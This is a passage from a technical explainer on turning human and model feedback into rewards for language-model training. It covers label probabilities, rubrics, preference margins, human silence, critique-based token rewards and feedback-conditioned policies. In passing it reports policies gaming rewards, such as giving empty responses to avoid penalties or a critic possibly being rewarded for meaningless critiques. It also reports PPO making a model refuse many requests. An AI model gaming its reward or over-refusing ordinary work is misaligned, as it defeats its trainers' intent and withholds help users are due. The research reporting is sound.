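$$r = \sum_{\ell} c_\ell \, P(\ell \mid x, y)$$

Here $\ell$ ranges over the labels, $c_\ell$ is the number assigned to label $\ell$, and $P(\ell \mid x,y)$ is the probability the judge gives that label for response $y$ to prompt $x$, rescaled so that the labels' probabilities add up to one. If "good" is coded as 1 and "bad" as 0, the reward is the probability of "good".

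Using the probability of a label as the reward breaks many ties. Suppose the judge would label four responses "good", with probabilities of 0.92, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.71. The labels alone give advantages of zero, whereas the probabilities give 0.51, 0.10, 1.02 and −1.64. But GRPO also magnifies trivial differences. Probabilities of 0.990, 0.989, 0.991 and 0.988 give advantages of 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 and −1.34, even though a gap of a tenth of a percentage point is probably noise.

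With three labels, probabilities still need numeric codes to produce a single score. Suppose the judge gives one response a 40% chance of being good and a 60% chance of being bad, and is certain that another is acceptable. The calculation is the same as for policies P and Q, and which response scores higher again depends on the code for "acceptable". A probability also measures confidence rather than quality, so a dull but plainly correct answer might get 0.99 and a brilliant one in an unusual format 0.8.

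A probability used as a reward should at least be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the responses given a probability of 0.7 are good. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, obtained such probabilities from inside a model instead of from its label tokens. They trained the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to retract or correct its own false claims. A stronger model with web search first labelled a sample of these repairs as successful or not. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict the labels, and used the predicted probability as part of the reward.

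Using the probes to pick the best of 256 candidate repairs for each false claim gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than having Gemma grade its own repairs from 1 to 10. But the probes had an advantage because they were trained on the stronger model's labels, and essentially the same labelling procedure was used to judge the final results. Gemma had no such training for its grading. The experiment supports training a calibrated probe, but doesn't show that label probabilities beat numerical grades from the same judge.

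Over the first 300 training steps, the probes cost about $3,800, while having the stronger model judge every repair would have cost an estimated $344,000. The full system, which also inserted the repairs into the text as the model wrote, cut false claims by 58%. The trained policy alone accounted for only 10 of those percentage points.

### Adding up a rubric

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with a list of narrower ones. For the email to the professor, it might ask whether the reply apologises, proposes a new date, sounds polite and is brief. The judge answers yes or no to each item, and a weighted sum turns the answers into a score:

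$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The answer $b_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $w_i$ is the item's weight. Each item has only two answers, so there is no middle label to convert into a number. But somebody still has to choose the weights, and that choice can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example of separate scores for politeness and honesty.

When GRPO trains on rubric scores, an item that every response in the group passes adds the same amount to every reward, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. Once the policy always apologises, for example, the apology item has no further effect, and training concentrates on the items that some responses still fail. A rubric also produces fewer ties than a single label. If each of four equally weighted items independently has a 90% chance of a yes, eight responses all get the same total about 3% of the time, compared with 43%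 for a single label at 90%. Items in real rubrics are usually correlated, so the gain would be smaller.

AgentEvolver provides some evidence that explicit criteria help. It uses a language model to score whole attempts at tasks that the system invented. The agent barely improved when the judge had no stated principles. Adding scoring criteria raised the agent's performance significantly, and adding a reference solution brought it close to that of an agent trained on human-curated data. However, this test changed the judge's instructions and did not compare ways of adding up its answers.

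A weighted sum lets high scores on some items make up for a low score on another. A reply that invents an illness as an excuse could fail an honesty item and still get a combined score of 0.9. Multiplying the item scores prevents this, because a single 0 makes the whole product 0. Prasad and colleagues multiplied the probe's probability by two grades from Gemma, one for whether the repair was legible and one for whether it stayed on topic, so that the policy could not get a high reward for unreadable text that scored well on the probe.

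Multiplying yes-or-no scores works badly for a weak policy. Suppose each of four items independently has a 30% chance of a yes. A response passes all four less than 1% of the time, so in 94% of groups of eight, every product is 0 and the policy learns nothing. With an equally weighted sum, all eight scores are equal in only about 0.1% of groups. A sensible compromise is to multiply only by the items that no other quality should offset, such as honesty or safety, and add up the rest.

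### Margins for the strength of a preference

Labels on comparisons, such as "slightly better" and "much better", also need to be turned into numbers. The usual method, from Llama 2, is to subtract a margin $m$ from the score gap inside σ, with a larger $m$ for stronger preferences.

The margin changes what the scores mean. Suppose three out of four annotators prefer response A to response B. Without a margin, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log 3, or 1.1. The sigmoid of 1.1 is 0.75, the share of annotators who chose A. Now suppose all the annotators, including those who chose B, call their preference strong, and the developer sets $m$ to 3. The loss is then lowest at a gap of 3.7, whose sigmoid is 0.98. The gap now combines how many people prefer A with how strongly they prefer it, and nobody can recover either from the scores alone.

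A policy trained on these scores would also change. With the earlier example's β of 0.5 and a reference policy that writes A 40% of the time, the best policy writes A 86% of the time if the gap is 1.1 and 99.9% of the time if it is 3.7. The developer may want the higher rate if the preference really is strong. But the developer chose the margin of 3, and a margin of 1 would have given a gap of 1.8.

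### Whether people's labels behave like rewards

All of these mappings assume that a label means the same thing whenever someone gives it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system that coded a trainer's approval as +0.5, disapproval as −0.5 and silence as 0, and used these values as the reward. The system learned useful behaviour when the trainer was consistent but did worse otherwise.

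Inconsistency may be normal, because people judge an action against what they expect. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones, but had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, one group saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, another saw an "alright" dog that took a needlessly long detour, and a third saw a good dog that took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every group saw the detour. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (high praise).

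The first step of that last round was identical for everyone, but the average rating was 9.8 after the bad dog, −18.3 after the alright dog and −10.8 after the good one. The sign of the feedback depended on the dog's earlier behaviour. The workers gave their ratings with a slider, but converting those ratings to "good" and "bad" would have given the same step opposite labels.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles an advantage more than a reward. Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 1, the detour 2 and the shortest safe route 3. The detour then has an advantage of 1 for a dog that normally takes the worst route and −1 for a dog that normally takes the best one. On this account, people praise an improvement, stop once it is routine, and later criticise it when the learner can do better. They built a training method, COACH, that uses the trainer's feedback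 directly in place of the advantage, and used it to teach a robot five behaviours.

The experiment is stronger evidence against a fixed reward than for this replacement. An alright dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but it got the lowest average rating (though this did not differ statistically significantly from the good dog's rating). Perhaps the workers were losing patience with a dog that had not improved in three rounds. They had also heard at the start whether their dog was bad, alright or good, which may have affected what they expected of it.

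For language models, the finding suggests caution about pooling labels collected over a long period. Annotators might call an answer "good" when the model is weak and "bad" a year later, once they expect more of the model. A reward model trained on both labels would learn a blend of the two standards. Pairwise comparisons are less affected, because the annotator's expectation cancels out if it applies equally to both responses.

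### What silence means

People who train an agent often give no label. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked volunteers to teach a virtual dog to chase rats that approached from different sides of the screen. The volunteers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In 125 of 227 training sessions, they usually rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones. In 93 they usually responded to both, in 6 they mostly just punished mistakes, and in 3 they rarely responded. The researchers had recruited partly from dog-training communities, where rewards without punishment are a common method. Responding to both was much more common among online workers.

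Silence after a move is bad news from someone who only rewards and good news from someone who only punishes, so no single code for it can suit both. Loftin and colleagues instead treated each response, including silence, as evidence about which move the trainer wanted. Let ε be the chance that the trainer misjudges a move, $\mu^+$ the chance of silence after a move the trainer thinks correct, and $\mu^-$ the chance of silence after one the trainer thinks wrong. Then

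$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

For a trainer who mostly rewards, with $\mu^+$ at 0.1, $\mu^-$ at 0.9 and ε at 0.05, silence has a probability of 0.14 after a correct move and 0.86 after a wrong one, so it is about six times as likely after a mistake. Swapping the two values of μ makes silence about six times as likely after a correct move. If they are equal, silence provides no information about whether the move was correct.

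The researchers compared a learner based on this model, SABL, with two that coded reward as +1 and punishment as −1 and chose the move with the highest average. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the numerical learners. SABL was set to assume equal values of μ, so it ignored silence, as did one of the numerical learners. The numerical learners added up repeated button presses after a move, whereas SABL used only the last press, so people could correct a mistake immediately. That difference may explain much of the gap, which would weaken the result as evidence against numerical codes.

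A second study tested silence more directly with I-SABL, an extension of SABL that estimated each trainer's habits from their feedback and interpreted silence accordingly. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. In simulations, misreading silence was worse than ignoring it. A learner that took silence for approval failed to find the right behaviour in most runs when the trainer gave only rewards.

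Coding silence as 0 also distorts a move's average score over time. If a trainer rewards a move five times and then says nothing the next five times because the dog has learned it, the average falls from 1 to 0.5. This pattern is common. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) notes from earlier studies that people give plenty of feedback early in training and very little later. Some of that decline may be due to fatigue rather than the learner's behaviour.

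A developer can settle part of the question before collecting any labels by telling trainers how the agent will interpret their feedback. In work that Zhang and colleagues review, researchers told some trainers that the agent would take their silence as approval and others that it would take it as disapproval. The meaning of the trainers' silence changed accordingly, and the agent performed well only when it interpreted silence as the trainers had been told it would.

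## Turning written critiques into scores

Luo and colleagues give an example of two responses, one correct but redundant and the other compact but with many typos, whose critiques could both be converted into a reward of 0.8. Suppose the responses are two drafts of the student's email. The redundant draft reads: "I am sorry the assignment is late. I apologise for the lateness. I will submit it on Friday." The compact draft reads: "Sory its late. Will sumbit Friday."

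A developer could turn the critique of the repetitive draft into scores in at least four ways: keep only the judge's final rating, score the phrases the critique refers to, compare the draft with a corrected version, or test whether the critique leads to a better draft. Each method keeps a different part of the critique and adds its own kind of error.

### Keeping only the verdict

The usual method is verdict extraction, in which a program keeps the verdict at the end of a generative reward model's critique and discards the rest. For the repetitive draft, the model might write "The second sentence repeats the apology, but everything is correct. Rating: 8/10." The program would keep only the rating, converted to 0.8.

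*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes an ideal scalar reward as roughly a weighted sum of the response's scores on separate qualities. If concision and spelling count equally, the repetitive draft might score 0.6 for concision and 1.0 for spelling, and the short draft the reverse, so both would get a reward of 0.8.

Suppose GRPO compares these two drafts with two others that scored 0.5 and 0.3. The drafts that scored 0.8 each get an advantage of 0.94, which GRPO applies to every token. Training therefore makes the second apology more likely in one draft and the misspellings more likely in the other, because the score keeps only the critique's overall judgment that the draft was fairly good. A draft with neither fault would score higher and push training away from both faults, but the policy has to sample one first.

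This mapping adds error because the judge must weigh the flaws without being told how much a repeated sentence should lower the score relative to a typo. It could easily have given a 7 instead of the 8, and the score need not follow from the critique at all. Luo and colleagues add that people's comments are often mixed, emotional or uncertain. A remark like "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" has no obvious score.

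Judges that compare two responses don't need a rating scale, but they have their own biases. Generative judges can favour one position, so *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, runs each comparison twice with the responses in opposite orders and averages the results. A judge that always picked the first response would then score 50%. *RightDiff* (2026) warns that general-purpose models used as judges without further training tend to rely on stylistic shortcuts.

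As with single labels, developers often use the probability of the verdict as a finer reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe how this works for comparisons. The policy first writes a reference response $o_{\text{ref}}$ by choosing the likeliest token at each step. The judge then compares a sampled response $o$, labelled A, with the reference, and the reward is the probability it gives to the letter A:

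$$r(x,o) = \pi_\phi(\text{A} \mid x, o, o_{\text{ref}})$$

This works badly if the judge writes a critique first, because the critique usually determines which letter the judge picks. Suppose 70% of the critiques a judge might write favour the sampled response, and the judge always gives the favoured response's letter a probability of 0.99. A single critique then produces a reward of either 0.99 or 0.01. Averaging over many critiques would give about 0.70, but the developer would have to generate them all.

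RRC instead has the judge compare the responses in a group with one another, and rewards each response in proportion to the number of others it beat. If the judge's preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, the method drops the preferences that had the least support in repeated votes. A variant compares the sampled responses with a fixed set of "anchor" responses from a reference policy.

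The researchers tested these rewards with an 8-billion-parameter judge. On AlpacaEval2, a test of open-ended chat, a policy trained on verdict probabilities scored 35.8%. Counting wins within the group raised this to 38.7%, and counting wins against anchors raised it to 39.4%, or 41.3% when the judge voted eight times on each comparison. The paper presents anchors as needing less computation, but that depends on using few of them. Eight responses form 28 pairs, whereas comparing each response with eight anchors takes 64 judgements.

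Within a group, win counts mostly don't show how much better one response is than another, although the paper also says they do. If the judge ranks four responses consistently, the counts are always 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, even if the responses are nearly identical. Anchors handle this better, since two similar responses can beat the same number of anchors.

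### Scoring the phrases a critique refers to

A single rating gives no hint of where the fault is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, a separate group from the RRC researchers, tried to preserve that information. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o reason about a response, write a critique, and then list "good spans" and "poor spans". Each span had to be an exact quotation from the response, and the critique had to support its label. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to produce the same kind of critique and lists. While the policy trained, this reward model assessed each new response, and software turned its lists into a reward for every token:

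$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if token } t \text{ is in a good span} \\ -1 & \text{if token } t \text{ is in a poor span} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The basic update then weights each token's gradient by its own reward:

$$\sum_t \delta_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. The critique only determines the reward each token gets. The researchers say the method doesn't differentiate through the text, although its name suggests that it does.

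For the repetitive draft, the reward model would probably list "I apologise for the lateness" as a poor span and "I will submit it on Friday" as a good one. For the short draft, it would list the misspelled words as poor. The two critiques no longer get the same score, because the penalties fall in different places. But the reason for each penalty and its severity are still lost, since a repeated apology, a typo and a lie would all get −1.

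Text2Grad trains with PPO, which also makes the location of a fault less precise, because the advantages it computes spread each reward back over earlier tokens. With a typical decay of 0.95 per token, a token ten places before a fault receives 60% of the faulty token's penalty, before PPO subtracts its baseline. A single reward at the end of the response is even less precise. For a fault 20 tokens from the end, applying the penalty at the faulty token makes that token's penalty about 2.8 times as large as applying it at the end.

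Matching critiques to words introduces a new source of error. Omissions are the hardest case, because missing text has no span. In one of the paper's examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's worry that a manuscript may be rejected. The spans marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", but the critique wasn't about either phrase. The critique of the curt reply to the professor, "No apology and no new date", would have the same problem.

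The trained reward model also disagreed with GPT-4o about which tokens were poor. On UltraFeedback, a set of general questions, the model found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor, and GPT-4o had marked 46% of the tokens that the model marked as poor. On code, the two figures were much better, at 71% and 84%. Wang and colleagues argue that missing a poor token does less harm than giving a token the wrong sign. That seems right, but on UltraFeedback over half of the model's penalties fell on tokens that GPT-4o had considered neutral or good.

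Even so, Text2Grad beat scalar-reward PPO on all three kinds of task. Summaries were measured with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the summary and one written by a person.

| Task | PPO with a scalar reward | Text2Grad, spans labelled without a prior explanation | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
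| Code (average share of problems solved) | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| General questions (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 32.4% | 28.6% | 34.7% |

When GPT-4o labelled spans without first writing an explanation, the policy did worse than ordinary PPO on two of the three tasks. The explanation apparently improves the labels, even though the policy never receives it. When about 70% of tokens were labelled instead of 30%, the ROUGE-L score for summaries fell to 0.196, which the researchers attribute to labels on function words. The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the benefit of placing rewards on phrases, because Text2Grad's reward model also learned from GPT-4o's detailed annotations.

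### Comparing a response with its correction

Span labels require someone, or some model, to write critiques for the training data. Zhou, Ji and colleagues, in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (2025), used only ordinary preference pairs. Their reward model reads a response and writes a corrected one. For each pair, it learns to turn the rejected response $y_l$ into the preferred response $y_w$, and to copy $y_w$ unchanged:

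$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y_w \mid x, y_l) - \log P(y_w \mid x, y_w)$$

The researchers call the reward model's output "language feedback," but it is a revised draft rather than a critique. For the repetitive draft, the reward model might write "I am sorry the assignment is late. I will submit it on Friday." This version removes the repeated sentence without describing it as redundant.

Software then compares the two versions. Every token before the first difference gets +1. From there on, the reward model reads the policy's own text and predicts each next token. A token that differs from the prediction gets −1. One that matches gets 0 rather than +1, because it follows text that the correction changed. The table shows the reward each word of the repetitive draft might get.

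| Part of the draft | Labelled spans | Comparison with a correction |
|---|---|---|
| "I am sorry the assignment is late." | 0 | +1 |
| "I" | −1 | +1 |
| "apologise" | −1 | −1 |
| "for the" | −1 | 0 |
| "lateness." | −1 | −1 |
| "I will submit it on Friday." | +1 | 0 |

The word "lateness" gets −1 because the reward model predicted "delay", although either word would do. The method therefore introduces an error by treating a difference in wording as a fault. The training data probably make this worse, because the preferred response in a pair is usually a separate answer, not an edited copy of the rejected one, so the reward model learns to replace good wording along with bad. In a related method in the survey by Zhong and colleagues, a generative reward model rewrites the response under a minimum-editing constraint before contrasting the two versions, which should reduce the problem. The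 promise to submit on Friday also gets no credit here, even though the correction contains it.

In tests on three tasks with models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on these token rewards to one trained with ordinary PPO 76.9% of the time on average. When the researchers instead trained a policy on the sum of each response's token rewards, discarding their positions, it still beat ordinary PPO about 73.5% of the time. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from training the reward model to write corrections, and less from assigning rewards to the right tokens.

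Rewarding tokens separately mattered more on a safety task. Ordinary PPO made the smaller model refuse so many requests that its usefulness score fell from −3.45 to −9.57. Training on the totals lowered the score to −9.16, but training on separate token rewards lowered it only to −4.14, and GPT-4 also rated the answers safer. On a dialogue summarisation task, where 61% of the preferred summaries were the longer ones, ordinary PPO increased the smaller model's average summary length from 147 to 162. Both versions of the new reward kept the average within two of 147.

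The balance of positive and negative rewards mattered. When Zhou and colleagues removed the positive ones, the 2-billion-parameter model gave an empty response 68.5% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model 86% of the time. An empty response has no tokens to penalise, so it gets the highest possible total reward.

### Valuing a critique by the revision it leads to

The methods so far use a critique or a correction to score a response. Another approach scores the critique itself by giving it to a model and checking whether the revised response is better. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, trained a small critic, with 770 million parameters, to write critiques for GPT-3, which they left unchanged. The critic read a task and GPT-3's first answer and wrote a critique, and GPT-3 revised the answer. For plans and summaries, the critic's reward was the similarity between the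 revised answer $\hat{y}_{\text{new}}$ and a reference answer $y$:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\text{ROUGE-1} + \text{ROUGE-2} + \text{ROUGE-L}\big)(\hat{y}_{\text{new}},\, y)$$

ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. For a third task, alphabetizing lists of words, the reward depended on how many words someone would have to insert, remove or replace to correct the list.

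GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly at first and 66.1% after reading the trained critic's comments. But it reached 65.9% when every comment was "Improve the answer." Comments from a critic that had only learned to imitate example critiques misled GPT-3 and cut its score to 38.9%, while accurate critiques raised it to 75.9%. The trained critic's comments helped more on plans for everyday tasks, where GPT-3's ROUGE-L score was 21.3 with them, 15.5 with "Improve the answer." and 39.1 with critiques written by people.

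This reward doesn't require the critique to be readable, so a meaningless string would receive the full reward if it led GPT-3 to a good output. Akyürek and colleagues saw little sign of critiques becoming unreadable, but they had no explicit safeguard against it.

An email or a story has no single reference answer to compare with. For such writing, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward from a judge that sees the first draft and the revision but not the critique. The judge gives 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if the revision is worse. The critic writes four critiques of the same draft, the policy revises the draft once for each, and GRPO compares the four rewards.

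Suppose the critiques of the repetitive draft are "The second sentence repeats the apology", "Improve the reply", "Sound more formal" and "Add a joke". If the policy also removes the repetition when told only to improve the reply, the first two revisions both score 1. If the other two revisions score 0.5 and 0, the advantages are 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Training therefore encourages the vague critique as much as the accurate one.

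This is an error of attribution, and Kim and colleagues measured how large it can be. They had the same 8-billion-parameter model revise the same drafts with different feedback, then scored the revisions on WritingBench. The first drafts averaged 72.33.

| Feedback given to the model | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
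| A critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| The matching critique | +2.78 |

About a third of the improvement that followed a matching critique would have happened without any critique. The other two thirds depended on what the critique contained, since a critique of a different draft was worse than none.

In the opposite error, a sound critique gets a low score because the policy can't carry it out. For one martial-arts story, a judge rated a critique from a 32-billion-parameter model at 9.00 out of 10 and one from an 8-billion-parameter model at 8.33. The larger model's critique called for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, characters and ending, but the policy managed only fragments of it. Another judge rated how well each revision followed its critique, giving 3.50 for the larger model's critique and 8.75 for the smaller model's, which called for more modest changes. The score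 depends on the reviser as well as the critique, so it may go out of date as the policy improves.

In TAIScore, Kim and colleagues' own reward, the judge also receives the critique. It rates from 1 to 10 whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the revision followed it, and whether the targeted aspect improved. The critiques in the table above came from a critic trained on TAIScore. Critiques from a critic trained on the 1, 0.5 or 0 reward improved the drafts by 2.11 points.

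These numbers train the critic and affect the policy only indirectly. The policy then learns from pairs of a first draft and a better revision, using Direct Preference Optimization. It reads the whole critique while revising, but afterwards it learns to imitate only the revised draft, which has one apology.

After this training, the policy scored 75.63 on WritingBench with the simpler reward and 75.96 with TAIScore. The gap was much wider on one part of HelloBench, another writing test, where the scores were 45.1 and 53.8. Alternating between training the critic and training the policy for three rounds raised the WritingBench score to 76.72.

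### Whether generative reward models are more accurate

Converting critiques into scores might be worthwhile if models that write their judgements judge better than models that output a score. In a fairly direct comparison, the RRC researchers trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter language model on the same 40,500 preference examples. The generative model was significantly better at picking the preferred response on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. But it had also learned from people's written reasons, which the scalar model never saw, and this may explain some of its lead.

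Little of that lead carried over to the policy. With verdict probabilities as the reward, the policy trained with the generative model scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval2, compared with 30.5% for the one trained with the scalar model. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the generative model's policy scored higher on AlpacaEval2 (35.8% to 33.2%) but lower on WildBench, another chat test (48.3% to 49.8%). Counting wins within the group instead raised the generative model's results to 38.7% on AlpacaEval2 and 56.6% on WildBench. This suggests that the verdict probabilities failed to capture much of the judge's ability.

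Zhou and Li (2026) found in *RMGAP* that generative models had no overall lead. They tested whether reward models adapt to what a user asks for, such as a terse legal definition or a chatty explanation for teenagers. Each of their 1,097 test cases has four responses in different styles. Each response is paired with a request that it fits best, and each request is phrased in three ways. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right and pick the best of four responses 25% of the time.

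| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four picked | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters, scalar | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters, ranks all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters, rates each separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, used as a verifier | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |

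The best scalar model matched a generative model nearly 30 times its size and was far more consistent. The consistency measure counts even a swap of the two worst responses as a failure, but the same rule applied to the scalar model. *CAMEL* (2026) likewise describes scalar reward models as typically efficient and stable.

These results are weaker evidence against generative reward models trained to judge. Zhou and Li prompted general-purpose models to act as the generative judges in the table, while the scalar model had been trained on preferences. Language models wrote the requests and responses, and the responses differ mainly in style, so the test is little evidence of how well the models judge facts or reasoning. Zhou and Li did not train any policies on the rewards.

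Their results do show that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on how it produces its score. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 ranked 66.8% of pairs correctly as a verifier, 58.2% when it ranked all four responses at once, and 43.8% when it rated each response separately. The last figure is below chance, probably because a judge that rates in whole numbers often gives two responses the same rating, and the test counts a tie as a mistake.

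## Training a model on feedback text without an explicit score

The methods described so far turn a critique into numbers before the policy learns from it. Luo and colleagues instead train what they call a feedback-conditional policy, which takes the feedback as text in its input. The policy learns to write a response given both the prompt and the feedback that the response received, so it learns to write the curt reply to the professor when the input contains "No apology and no new date". After training, users put praise before the prompt, and the model writes the kind of response that tends to get such praise.

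Luo and colleagues wanted to keep the detail in the feedback and also to avoid comparing scores across tasks, since high scores are much easier to earn on a simple mathematics problem than on a hard programming one. GRPO already removes part of that problem by comparing responses to the same prompt.

### Earlier ways of conditioning on an outcome

Researchers had tried asking a model for the outcome they wanted well before this. In upside-down reinforcement learning (2019), an agent learns which actions went with which total reward, and a user then requests a high total. Decision Transformers popularized the approach in 2021. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) reviews this work and others' finding that requesting a very high total can favour actions that reached it by luck.

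*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers from 2023 that conditioned language-model policies on feedback. According to Tayal and colleagues, another early study, by Scheurer and colleagues, trained on the improved response without the critique, while ALT, a 2024 method, kept the feedback in the model's input. Luo and colleagues extended the approach to free-form comments and added a second stage, in which the policy learns from feedback on its own new responses.

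### Learning which responses attract which feedback

In the offline stage, the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ writes responses, and a person or a judge model comments on each one. Let $p(c \mid x,y)$ be the probability that response $y$ to prompt $x$ receives the comment $c$. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(\cdot \mid x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big]$$

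One way to train a model on written comments is ordinary maximum-likelihood training, which raises the probability of each token of the response, given the prompt, the comment and the tokens before it. Nobody has to sort the comments into good and bad ones, and a mixed comment such as "polite but far too long" needs no special treatment.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the policy would match the distribution that Bayes' rule gives:

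$$\pi^*(y \mid x,c) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,p(c \mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,p(c \mid x,y')}$$

Suppose again that A and B are the only possible replies to the student and that the reference policy writes A 40% of the time. A reviewer says "Polite and complete" about 60% of A replies and, through carelessness, about 5% of B replies. Of all replies, 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% are A with this comment and 0.6 × 0.05 = 3% are B with this comment, so 89% of the replies that get the comment are A. A perfectly trained policy would therefore write A 89% of the time when its input contains "Polite and complete".

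Real datasets are limited and may contain few responses that received only praise. Luo and colleagues hope that the policy can combine what it learned from mixed comments. They compare this to an image generator that can draw a banana surfing after being trained on separate captions about bananas and surfers. The formula can't guarantee this, since it covers only comments that occur in the data. Their experiments didn't directly test whether the policy can satisfy a new combination, because they took the test-time comments from the pool they had collected.

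### The implicit reward

Luo and colleagues prove that the target policy also solves a standard RLHF problem. Take one positive comment, $c^+$, and let the reward be the logarithm of the probability of receiving it. With a KL penalty whose β is 1, the objective for a policy π is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log p(c^+ \mid x,y)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,p(c^+ \mid x,y)}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

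By Bayes' rule, the top of that fraction equals $\pi^*(y \mid x,c^+)\,P(c^+ \mid x)$, where $P(c^+ \mid x)$ is the overall chance that a response from the reference policy gets the comment. Substituting this gives

$$J(\pi) = \log P(c^+ \mid x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x,c^+)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so conditioning on the praise gives exactly the best policy. The earlier rule for the best policy gives the same result, because $e^{r/\beta}$ equals $p(c^+ \mid x,y)$ here.

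| Policy | Probability of A | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.40 | −2.00 | 0 | −2.00 |
| Always A | 1.00 | −0.51 | 0.92 | −1.43 |
| Conditioned on "Polite and complete" | 0.89 | −0.79 | 0.52 | −1.31 |

Developers can't maximise $J$ directly, because that requires the exact probability that a person would type a given sentence, which they can't compute. Maximum likelihood needs only the person's comments, which they can collect. It minimises the KL divergence in the other direction, from π* to the policy. Both objectives have the same optimum if the policy can match π* exactly.

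If correct answers always get praise and wrong ones never do, the target policy is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed. Training only on correct answers has the same target, so in that case the feedback text adds nothing beyond a pass/fail label.

This implicit scalar gives fairly little support to the reward hypothesis. Any target policy $\pi^*$ that the reference policy could produce is optimal for the reward $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so such a scalar almost always exists, whatever the training method, and its existence doesn't show that the person's goal was a scalar. This one measures how likely a reviewer is to write a particular sentence, not how good the response is. Each comment also defines its own reward, and a single trained policy covers all of them, so the user chooses one at test time. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening,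 Hübotter et al., 2026) derives a similar implicit reward, under idealised assumptions, for a method that learns from users' follow-up messages.

### How much conditioning can improve a policy

Tayal and colleagues observe that learning from verbal feedback lacks formal guarantees. Russo provides some for success conditioning, a closely related method in which a policy learns to imitate only its successful attempts. Success can be defined as receiving a particular comment. He proves that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate, and that the gain depends on how much success rates differ between actions.

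In the email example, the replies differ a lot in how likely they are to earn "Polite and complete", and conditioning on that feedback raises its chance from 27% to 54%. In Russo's example, a policy picks equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success raises the policy's success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. A reviewer who praises nearly everything would therefore teach the policy very little.

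The choice of praise matters too. If a reviewer calls excellent replies "superb" and decent ones "good", asking for "good" favours the decent ones. Asking for the most extravagant praise is also risky. Russo simulates 99 very erratic options that average 0.5 and one that reliably gets about 0.9. Counting only fairly high results as successes helps find the reliable option, but beyond some point a stricter threshold favours erratic options that occasionally do very well. Asking for a comment that a judge writes rarely and somewhat at random could have the same effect.

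### Training on the policy's own responses

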